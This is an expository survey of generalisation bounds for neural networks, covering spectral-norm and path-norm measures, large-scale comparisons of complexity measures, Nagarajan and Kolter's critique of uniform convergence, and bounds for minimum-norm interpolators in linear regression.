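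$$K(h)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $h$ and every $\gamma>0$ then satisfy

$$R(h)\le\hat R_\gamma(h)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,K(h)}{\gamma\,n}\ln(\text{width})+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The parts do the following:

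- $\hat R_\gamma(h)$ is the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less. A larger $\gamma$ raises this term but lowers the next one, and we may choose $\gamma$ after training.
- $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length $B$, then $\|X\|/n=B/\sqrt n$, so the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ as long as nothing else changes.
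- The product of spectral norms limits the amplification. It can grow exponentially with depth: if every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 32 for five layers and 1,024 for ten.
- The matrices $M_i$ are reference points that we fix before seeing the data. They can be zero, the random starting weights or, for residual networks, the identity matrix.
- The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ measures how far each unit's incoming weights are from their reference values and adds up these distances over the layer. With $M_i=0$, dividing by the spectral norm gives a ratio between 1 and the number of units, and the ratio is close to 1 if a single unit has nearly all the weight.
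- The exponents determine how the layers combine. If all $L$ layers have the same ratio $r$, the second bracket equals $L^{3/2}r$.

The proof approximates each weight matrix by one from a finite collection. An approximation error in one layer grows by at most a factor of the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. This limits how many networks we need to approximate all those with given norms, which in turn limits the Rademacher complexity. No step uses the training method, but the bound's value can differ between a network that fitted true labels and one that fitted random labels.

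Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD and no regularisers. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After normalisation, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, and much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. The product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

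The bound therefore at least changes in the right direction in the random-label test. But the theorem does not explain why training on true labels leads to large normalised margins, which Bartlett and colleagues list as an open problem. They also prove that if the product of spectral norms is capped for a class of networks, the Rademacher complexity of that class grows at least in proportion to the cap. A bound that improves on the product would therefore have to use some other property of the networks.

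### Flatness and rescaled weights

Flat solutions tolerate large changes to their weights, while in sharp ones small changes are enough to raise the training error. PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy weights are lower for flat solutions. One common measure of this kind is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\|w\|^2/(4\sigma^2)+\ln(n/\delta)+10}{n}},$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length of the vector of all weights and $\sigma$ is the largest noise level that keeps the training error below a set limit, such as 10%. Researchers also measure sharpness in the worst case, by searching for the most damaging change of a given size instead of adding random noise.

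Flatness and spectral norms are related. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) bounds how much a network's output changes when its weights are perturbed, and so bounds sharpness. The resulting generalisation bound also contains a product of spectral norms, but Bartlett and colleagues show that it never improves on theirs by more than logarithmic factors.

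Many of these measures have a flaw unrelated to training, which is that their values can change when the network's function does not. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. If a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, changing them to 20 and 0.3 therefore leaves the function the same but raises the sum of the squared weights from 13 to about 400. The solution also looks sharper, because noise of size 0.1 is a third of the new outgoing weight but only a thirtieth of the old one.

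The path norm avoids this problem. To compute it, we multiply the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, sum over all paths and take the square root. The path through the example unit contributes $4\times9=36$ before the change and $400\times0.09=36$ after it. The spectral complexity with $M_i=0$ also stays the same if we rescale whole layers, because the factors cancel in the product and the ratios don't change.

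### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter's criterion is that a bound should fall as fast as the real error when the training set grows. They tested whether the spectral bounds meet it on MNIST, using fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. To make runs on training sets of different sizes comparable, they stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training examples with a margin of at least 10.

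The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value but made the bounds nearly five times as large. Bounds that count weights do better in this respect, because they fall as $1/\sqrt n$.

The norms in the numerator cause the growth. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. If all five layers contribute equally to the product, each spectral norm grows as $n^{0.2}$, so the distance divided by the spectral norm also grows as $n^{0.2}$. Multiplying this ratio by the product of spectral norms and dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives $n^{1+0.2-0.5}=n^{0.7}$, close to the measured rate.

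Measuring distance from a point other than the starting weights would not have helped much. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, the distance between the trained networks grew with $n$ in a similar way, so no common centre can stay close to both. Requiring a larger margin did not remove the growth, and the distance from the starting weights also grew under a squared-error loss. Earlier work on kernel methods had attributed growing norms to noisy labels, but here the labels were clean.

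The result depends on the training settings, and the bounds behave better with larger batches. Nagarajan and Kolter still attribute the failure with small batches to a fault in uniform convergence itself. Small batches are a fair test because the theorems are stated for any training procedure and the networks trained this way generalised well.

### Ranking two thousand networks

Results from a single architecture and dataset could be unrepresentative. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on convolutional networks. The networks varied in seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), with three choices for each, which gave $3^7=2{,}187$ networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset of house numbers, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000.

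They trained every network to about the same training loss, because otherwise a measure could track test error only by reflecting how closely each network had fitted its training data. They also folded batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, which removes one way of rescaling weights without changing the network's function.

Jiang and colleagues' main score is Kendall's rank correlation. For each pair of networks, a measure scores $+1$ if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap, and $-1$ if it has the smaller gap. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for guessing. But a measure that perfectly reflected depth would still score 0.36, even though it was otherwise random. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the score using only pairs of networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged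 the results over the seven settings. The depth-only measure then scores only 0.11.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time, average | Only depth changes | Only dropout changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 |
| distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.83 |
| size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.52 |
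| inverse of the margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with random noise | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | −0.36 |
| worst-case sharpness, relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| noise in the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| true gap plus random error of about 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

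The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. Its product has more factors in deeper networks, but the deeper networks in this collection generalised better. Most of the norm measures also did badly when dropout varied, because more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms. Measuring the weights from zero instead of from their starting values improved the spectral bound's scores, but they were still negative.

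Reversing the spectral bound's ranking would make it one of the better predictors. It still would not explain generalisation, because the theorem links a small spectral complexity to a small generalisation gap, and in these networks a smaller complexity tends to go with a larger gap.

Sharpness did best, ranking about 74% of all pairs correctly when measured relative to the size of each weight. When only one setting changed, it did slightly better than the true gap with 2 points of random error added. But this measure is not a generalisation bound. Jiang and colleagues also derived bounds that account for the size of each weight, and these did not improve on the original PAC-Bayes and sharpness bounds.

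A measure could still rank the gaps well only because a setting affects both the measure and the gap. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure gives about the order of the gaps once up to two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), relative sharpness scored highest, at 0.054, which is about what the true gap would score with 5 points of random error added. This is modest evidence that sharpness itself matters.

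### Worst cases instead of averages

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to judging measures by their average performance. If a theory is supposed to explain the effect of depth, it fails when its measure is always wrong for one change of depth, and averaging hides that failure if the measure is right for most other changes.

The experiments used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Each test compares two configurations that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3. Ten random seeds for each configuration give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of pairs that a measure ranks wrongly, weighted by the size of the difference in their generalisation gaps. It excludes differences too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The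 robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any test.

In about 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures had at least one test in which it was wrong every time. The details vary by the kind of change:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. Some bounds based on products of norms grew with the training set, mostly for shallow, narrow networks, which agrees with the finding on MNIST.
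- For depth, many measures failed in most tests. Some PAC-Bayes measures did better in places, and one of them worked well for a change from three to four layers but failed completely from four to five.
- For width, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1. Only 328 of the 4,000 tests were usable, because changing the width hardly affected the gap.
- For the learning rate, norm measures did better than the others.

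The worst case is a severe standard because one bad test among thousands is enough to give a measure the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues do not treat it as conclusive, and they also report averages and the 90th percentile across tests. On average, path norms and flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures did fairly well in both studies, and spectral measures did badly. For depth on CIFAR-10, however, no measure did much better than chance on average, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that worked well. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, while those in the later study did not.

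Dziugaite and colleagues use a simpler model to explain why a norm can track the error without causing it. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a hyperplane. It picks the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A standard bound on its error is proportional to the length of this vector. Yet doubling the length changes no predictions, so the length can't be the cause of the small error. The length is informative because the SVM minimises it, and the minimum is smaller when the classes are farther apart.

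The SVM bound ignores the training procedure, since it holds for every weight vector that meets the margin condition, whatever method produced it. But its value tracks the difficulty of the data only because SVM training minimises the vector's length. A different method could return a much longer vector with the same error, and the bound would then be valid but uninformative.

### Changing only the optimiser

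Zhang and Louis found something similar in deep networks. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Between runs they changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. They focused on the path norm because many researchers consider it the strongest norm measure.

With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around $10^{-1}$ and moved up and down. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups, but the path norms still differed after being divided by the margin.

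The path norm can also keep changing after a network has fitted every training image. It slowly declined with SGD but rose from about $10^{-2}$ to 1 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps increasing the scale of the network's scores, which lowers the training loss but hardly affects the predictions. Jiang and colleagues stopped all their runs at about the same training loss, which would limit this change and may be one reason the path norm did better in their comparison.

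Like the norm measures, the PAC-Bayes measure with $\|w\|^2/(4\sigma^2)$ has problems. It was less sensitive to the optimiser, but it had nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors were very different and fell at different rates as the training sets grew. It also tracked label corruption poorly, rising from 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam but staying at about 12 to 13 with SGD as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. A bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data did separate the three datasets.

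For a stricter test, they changed the size of the weights without changing the function. Some networks with normalisation layers are scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not affect the output. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as a second run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match. After $t$ steps, the second run's weights are $\alpha^{-t}$ times those of the first, for some $\alpha<1$. For momentum 0.9, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows $\alpha=0.9995$, which makes the second run's weights about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps.

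Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights differs enormously between the twin networks, even though they compute the same function, so it can't be a property of the function alone. Folding the normalisation layers into the weights first, as Jiang and colleagues did, should remove this difference. The twins are therefore stronger evidence against raw norms than against norms in general.

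### Is sensitivity to the optimiser a fault?

Optimisers affect how well networks generalise, so a measure that ignored them would miss a real effect. Valle-Pérez and Louis include capturing differences between optimisation algorithms in their list of requirements. On this view, a measure that changes with the optimiser may reflect the optimiser's implicit bias.

Zhang and Louis discuss this objection and agree that a measure should respond when the optimiser changes the learned function in a way that matters. They criticise measures that change greatly while the test error and the predictions stay almost the same. They recommend comparing networks at the same stage, such as when each first fits all the training data, or rescaling the weights without changing the function.

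Their reply seems right, though it covers some of their experiments better than others. Two networks with the same test error can make different mistakes, so a change in the path norm between SGD and Adam could reflect a real difference between the functions the networks compute, but not in how well they generalise. If a measure changes by a factor of a million while the error stays the same, nobody can use it to compare networks trained with different optimisers, even if it works well for networks trained with one of them.

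Stability isn't enough either. Zhang and Louis also score measures by how much they vary between runs with nearly equal test errors. The number of weights gets a perfect score because it never changes for a given architecture, but it fails the random-label test for the same reason.

### Counting the directions that features use

A natural repair is to measure what the network does with its inputs instead of how large its weights are. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for fully connected networks. Let $F_{l-1}$ be the matrix of features that enter layer $l$, with one column for each training example, and let $d_l$ be the number of units in layer $l$. Leaving out constants, some logarithmic factors and a condition discussed below, their bound on the gap between test and training loss is

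$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\text{eff}}\left(F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^\top\right)}.$$

The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably. A layer may have 1,000 units, but if its features nearly lie on a plane, only two directions count. More exactly, let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of a matrix $G$, which measure how strongly the features extend in each direction. For weights of length at most $R$ and a precision $\epsilon$,

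$$d_{\text{eff}}(G)=\frac12\sum_{k:\ \lambda_kR^2\ge n\epsilon^2/2}\ln\frac{8R^2\lambda_k}{n\epsilon^2}.$$

The size of the weights now appears inside a logarithm. Making $R$ ten times as large adds only about 2.3 to the effective dimension for each direction already in the sum, though it may also bring in new directions. In the spectral bound, multiplying one layer's weights by ten while the margin stays the same multiplies the main term by ten.

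Li and Xu report that their measure falls as networks get larger and that SGD with momentum finds solutions where it is low. They also report that training compresses the features into fewer directions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank close to zero. They describe their bounds as orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones based on model size or products of norms.

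The number of units still matters. For a network like the one in the MNIST experiment, with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs, the factors $d_l+d_{l-1}$ add up to 8,986. With 60,000 examples and an effective dimension of 10 in every layer, the expression is about 1.2 before any constants. With an effective dimension of 1, it is about 0.39. A wider network gets a better bound only if its effective dimension falls faster than its width grows.

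Li and Xu present their approach as an alternative to uniform convergence because each network has its own complexity. But their theorem, like the prior-weighted bound, holds for every setting of the weights at once, so it doesn't depend on how training found them.

The remaining difficulty is that the bound Li and Xu prove without further conditions can't be computed from the training set alone, because it also depends on the features of the whole population. It can be replaced by a quantity calculated from the training set only if the main directions of the features are nearly the same in the training set and the population. Li and Xu leave open whether natural properties of the features guarantee this, so for now that quantity can serve as a measure but not as an unconditional guarantee.

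## Uniform convergence over only the networks that training produces

Bounds based on norms and margins use the size of the weights to describe which networks training tends to reach. If such a bound is useless, a better description of those networks might still give a good one. Nagarajan and Kolter tested this by assuming perfect knowledge of the data distribution and the training procedure, and applying uniform convergence only to the hypotheses that training produces. In their examples, the resulting bound is still nearly vacuous, even though all of those hypotheses predict almost perfectly.

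### The smallest class that covers the trained network

Let $h_S$ be the hypothesis that a training procedure returns for the training set $S$, once we have fixed any random choices such as the starting weights. A bound may fail with probability $\delta$, so we can set aside the most awkward training sets, as long as their total probability is at most $\delta$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the collection of the remaining training sets, and let $H_{\mathcal S}$ contain $h_S$ for every $S$ in $\mathcal{S}$. Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound as the smallest $\epsilon$ for which some choice of $\mathcal{S}$ satisfies

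$$\left|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\right|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } h\in H_{\mathcal S}\text{ and every }S\in\mathcal{S},$$

where $\hat R_S(h)$ is the error of $h$ on $S$. The hypothesis and the training set vary separately here. A network trained on one typical sample must have an error close to its population error on every other typical sample too.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, $H_{\mathcal S}$ contains no bad networks, so excluding them cannot improve the bound. The random-label experiment left that option open, because it showed only that an architecture can represent bad networks. A theorist also cannot shrink $H_{\mathcal S}$ further without losing hypotheses that training returns on some typical samples. A two-sided bound that ignores the training procedure and treats all hypotheses alike has to cover at least this class, so it cannot be tighter than the bound over $H_{\mathcal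 S}$.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

Nagarajan and Kolter's simplest example is a linear classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise part has $D$ coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, whatever the label. The learner takes one gradient step from zero, which makes the weight vector the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

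$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and the margin is $y\,(w\cdot x)$. The signal parts of the training inputs add up to $2nu$, so the signal contributes $4n\|u\|^2=4$ to the margin of every input. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the noise in $w$, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/D}$. For a training input, $w$ also contains that input's own noise, which adds the squared length of the noise, about 32, to the margin.

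With 1,000 training examples and 1,000,000 noise coordinates, the standard deviation is about 1. The margins are then as follows.

| Input | Signal | Its own noise | Noise from other training inputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new input | 4 | – | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| training input | 4 | 32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| training input with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier gets a new input wrong only if the noise falls nearly four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. But if we negate the noise in every training input and keep the labels, it gets the whole dataset wrong.

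This bad dataset, $S'$, is exactly as likely to occur as $S$ because the normal distribution is symmetric about zero. With $\delta=0.05$, we may leave out 5% of the possible training sets. Whichever ones we choose, a randomly drawn $S$ has at most a 5% chance of being left out, and so does its counterpart $S'$. Both therefore remain in $\mathcal{S}$ for at least 90% of draws. The bound must then be at least as large as the difference between the population error of $h_S$, which is nearly 0, and its error on $S'$, which is 1, so it must be at least about 0.9999.

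The unlucky samples differ from one hypothesis to the next, and together they are too common to omit. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for any $\epsilon$ and any $\delta$ below 1/4, if $D is large enough compared with $n$, the true generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$ but the tightest bound is at least $1-\epsilon$. They also prove the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, where the number of noise coordinates only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

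Giving each hypothesis its own bound, as the norm-based theorems do, does not help. Almost every $h_S$ has a bad dataset among the typical ones, so its individual two-sided bound must also be close to 1.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained an ordinary ReLU network, with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, on data without separate noise coordinates. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1, and each sphere is a class. They trained the network with SGD on $n$ points, with $n$ between about 4,000 and 65,000, until it classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

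To build a bad dataset, they moved each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and switched its label. The points are spread uniformly over both spheres, so the new dataset is again as likely as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in it, even when there were 60,000. In most directions the decision boundary runs between the two spheres, but near a training point it bends so that the closest point of the other class is on the wrong side.

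### From the examples to deep networks

To conclude that uniform convergence cannot explain why deep networks generalise, we need three premises:

1. Networks trained on real data resemble the examples, in that they predict well but fail on some datasets that are as likely as their training sets.
2. The bounds that people prove limit the generalisation gap in both directions.
3. No other use of uniform convergence, such as applying it to a simpler predictor or to fewer hypotheses, gets round the bad datasets.

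Nagarajan and Kolter are more cautious than this. Their title includes the word "may", and they offer the first premise as a conjecture. They suggest that a trained network has a simple part, which decides most predictions, and a part made of meaningless signals from its training set. The second part distorts the decision boundary only where new data rarely fall. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin make a similar conjecture about networks that fit noisy data.

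Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks on separate samples of MNIST from the same initial weights, then tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between them. All of them had the same test error as the original two. Because the original two networks' weights were far apart, much of what each network learned from its own sample seems not to have affected its predictions on new images.

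### Do trained networks resemble the examples?

The sphere result depends on details of the set-up. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced it to the network's biases, which are constants added to the units' inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 1.1 multiplies the output by 1.1, so the output keeps its sign. The network therefore puts all points in a given direction from the centre into the same class. If it classifies a training point correctly, it must misclassify that point once it is moved to the other sphere. The network needs biases to use distance from the centre, which is the only difference between the classes.

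Bachmann and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks with a bias only at the output, for spheres of radius 1 and 1.11. Suppose the network outputs $1$ for the inner training points and $-1$ for the outer ones. After the move, its outputs are

$$1.11-0.11\,c\quad\text{and}\quad -0.901+0.099\,c,$$

where $c$ increases with the size of the bias and the number of training examples. The network gets every moved point wrong while $c$ is below about 9.1, and every moved point right once $c$ exceeds 10.1. In between, it gets only one of the two classes right. As the training set grows, $c$ approaches about 19, so the effect disappears with enough data. A larger output bias also removed it without more data, both in infinitely wide networks and in one with 1,000 units per layer.

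Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from this dataset and does not carry over directly to others. Their remedy deals with only one kind of bad dataset, so it does not prove that uniform convergence would then give a good bound, but it makes the sphere example much weaker evidence about networks in general. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the network classified the moved points correctly when the outer sphere had radius 2. They reply, in an argument they call very informal, that a practical bound must hold for many distributions at once, and that small distortions in the boundary could still cause the problem for some of them.

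The linear example also differs from real networks in its margins, which are about 36 on training inputs and only about 4 on new ones. In the published reviews of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper, one referee asked whether such bumps in the output around training points made the examples less relevant to practice. On MNIST, the average training and test margins differed by much less than 10, and the difference shrank roughly as $n^{-0.33}$. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that their proof relies on misclassified points, not the bumps. That defends the theorem, but the referee's doubt about relevance still seems fair for the linear example. The spheres example is closer to MNIST because its difference in margins also shrinks, though more slowly.

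Another referee called the linear construction a bit of a "straw man" because it uses no regularisation. The authors replied that networks often generalise without it, and the referee raised the paper's score. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. But weight decay would change little in the linear example. The noise vectors of different training inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles, so a penalised fit still gives every example about the same influence. The penalty shrinks $w$ without changing its direction much, and the classifier still gets the negated inputs wrong. A penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero could remove the noise.

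Testing the first premise directly on photographs would require a transformation that leaves the distribution of photographs unchanged but makes the network fail on its transformed training set. The noise and the spheres have exact symmetries that provide such a transformation, but photographs have few exact symmetries. The premise is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it for image classifiers.

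### Good classifiers that look bad

In each example, a good classifier does badly on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that it doesn't matter if a good network would do badly on some sample other than its training data. To guarantee that a trained network is accurate, we only need to show that bad networks rarely do well on their training data.

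Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) add in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that a one-sided version of the test cannot fail when training works. We can let $\mathcal{S}$ contain only the training sets for which training returns a good hypothesis. Every $h$ in $H_{\mathcal S}$ then has a small population error, which $R(h)-\hat R_S(h)$ cannot exceed. This argument is circular as an explanation, though, because choosing the class requires knowing that training works.

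Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result applies only to two-sided bounds, but they argue that existing proof techniques limit the gap in both directions, even when the final theorem mentions only one. This is true of the description-length bounds, for example. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for overestimates and underestimates, so the penalty for a hypothesis also bounds the gap in both directions, with twice the probability of failure. In the linear example, the penalty for $h_S$ must therefore be close to 1 for most draws of the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter prove a lower limit of only about 0.22 for one common way of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a bound for a single network. This limit is far above the true error but not vacuous.

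The second premise therefore holds for the main techniques in use, but nothing in the logic of generalisation requires it.

### Using a simpler predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, challenge the third premise. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate $q$, a simpler predictor that behaves much like the trained one. The expected generalisation gap of $h$ splits into three parts:

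$$\mathbb{E}[R(h)-\hat R(h)]=\mathbb{E}[R(h)-R(q)]+\mathbb{E}[R(q)-\hat R(q)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat R(q)-\hat R(h)].$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term, which is the surrogate's gap. The first and last terms compare the two predictors, one on new data and the other on the training data.

Setting all the linear classifier's noise weights to zero gives a surrogate that makes no mistakes, so the last two terms are zero. The first term is the 4 in 100,000 that we calculated from the normal distribution.

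Negrea and colleagues give a similar example with strings of bits, where the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. Their artificial learner labels every input correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 100 bits and 1,000 training examples, these exceptions are a negligible share of all inputs. Yet the flipped training set is as likely to be drawn as the original, and the learner mislabels all of it.

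For every prediction, the surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with new random bits. It then makes the original learner's mistake on a flipped training input with a probability of only about $2^{-k}$. If it replaces 20 of the 100 bits, the theorem limits the original learner's expected error to about 1.4%.

How much the surrogate forgets matters, and Negrea and colleagues point out the problem at each extreme. A surrogate that forgets nothing has the original problem, while forgetting everything makes the formula circular, because the surrogate's error is then the expected error we wanted to bound.

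Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered removing the noise weights, but they object that a bound for the reduced classifier does not fully explain the original. They and Negrea and colleagues mostly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence covers only part of it and that the comparison with the surrogate needs a separate argument. For a real network, that comparison can loosen the bound considerably, as Bazinet and colleagues' certificates showed. The obvious simplification may also fail. Bachmann and colleagues kept only the most important component of an infinitely wide network trained on the spheres. The simplified network classified new points perfectly, but with small training sets it still misclassified moved points.

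### Benign overfitting

A network that fits every label in a noisy dataset also fits the noise, and this overfitting is called benign if the network still predicts well on new data. Theorists have mostly studied benign overfitting in linear regression, where the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. If the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, no predictor can have a population loss below $\sigma^2$. When there are more input coordinates than training examples, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest of them, which is called the minimum-norm interpolator.

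Suppose each input has a few informative coordinates and a huge number of weak, uninformative ones. The interpolator can use the weak coordinates to fit the noise in the labels. Different inputs have nearly unrelated patterns in these coordinates, so the weights that fit the noise on one training input hardly affect the prediction for a new one.

Zhou and colleagues make this exact by letting the number of weak coordinates grow without limit while their total variance stays at $\lambda$. The interpolator's predictions on new data then match those of ridge regression on the informative coordinates alone, with a penalty of $\lambda$ on the squared weights. The interpolator's population loss approaches $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows, provided $\lambda$ grows more slowly than $n$.

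Two-sided uniform convergence fails here as well. In the simplest case, there are no informative coordinates and the labels are pure noise. The interpolator predicts almost exactly 0 for a new input, which is the best possible prediction and gives a loss of $\sigma^2$. If we negate the weak coordinates of the training inputs, the prediction for an input with label $y$ becomes $-y$, so the squared error is $4y^2$, which averages $4\sigma^2$. This exceeds the loss on new inputs by $3\sigma^2$, so the tightest two-sided bound is at least $3\sigma^2$, but a proof that the interpolator is nearly optimal needs a bound close to $\sigma^2$. Zhou and colleagues prove this lower limit for a wide range of interpolation methods. If the class contains every weight vector up to the interpolator's norm, the worst gap grows without limit.

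### Counting only predictors that fit the data

Zhou and colleagues recover a good bound by requiring convergence only over weight vectors that fit the training set exactly. A predictor that does well on new data but has high error on the training set does not fit that set exactly, so the bound no longer has to cover it. Vapnik and Leslie Valiant used the same restriction in the 1980s for problems without noise.

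In the model with weak coordinates, the worst population loss among interpolators whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times the minimum approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. An interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a loss of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$, though neither a low norm nor a perfect fit would guarantee this alone.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with normally distributed inputs in general. Let $T$ be the average squared length of an input, and let $w^*$ be the true weight vector. For any $B\ge\|w^*\|$, with high probability every interpolator with norm at most $B$ satisfies

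$$\text{population loss}\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2T}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. The leading factor of 1 is essential. A factor of 2 would only show that the loss is at most about twice the optimum. An earlier bound for more general data had a factor of $200{,}000\ln^3 n$.

We also need to know how large $B$ must be. If the weak directions are numerous enough, the minimum-norm interpolator has a norm of at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$. Substituting this for $B$ and ignoring the small corrections gives

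$$\text{population loss}\le\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\right)^2.$$

If $\sigma$ and $\|w^*\|$ are both 1 and $T$ is a hundredth of $n$, the bound is 1.21, compared with an optimum of 1.

For fixed $T$, the norm in this calculation grows as $\sqrt n$, because fitting more noisy labels requires larger weights. The bound divides $B^2$ by $n$, which cancels this growth. The growing norms that Nagarajan and Kolter found in networks therefore don't show that every norm-based bound must fail.

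The same repair works less well for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. If we delete its signal weights and keep only the noise weights, the resulting classifier has a lower norm than the original and still makes no training mistakes, with a margin of about 32 on each training input, but it does no better than chance on new inputs. A bound that covers every classifier with no training errors and a norm up to the original's must therefore be at least 0.5. Also requiring margins as large as the original's excludes the noise-only classifier only if the norm limit is within about 6% of the minimum, so a useful bound would again need very precise constants.

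### What the bound needs to know

Bartlett and Long prove a different limit, which does concern guarantees of good accuracy. They consider bounds on the excess loss (the population loss minus the smallest possible one) that depend only on the learned predictor, the sample size and the confidence level. Each bound must be valid for a broad set of distributions and must not get much worse when the sample grows slightly. For any such bound, there are harmless-looking distributions on which the minimum-norm interpolator's excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2 for most sample sizes.

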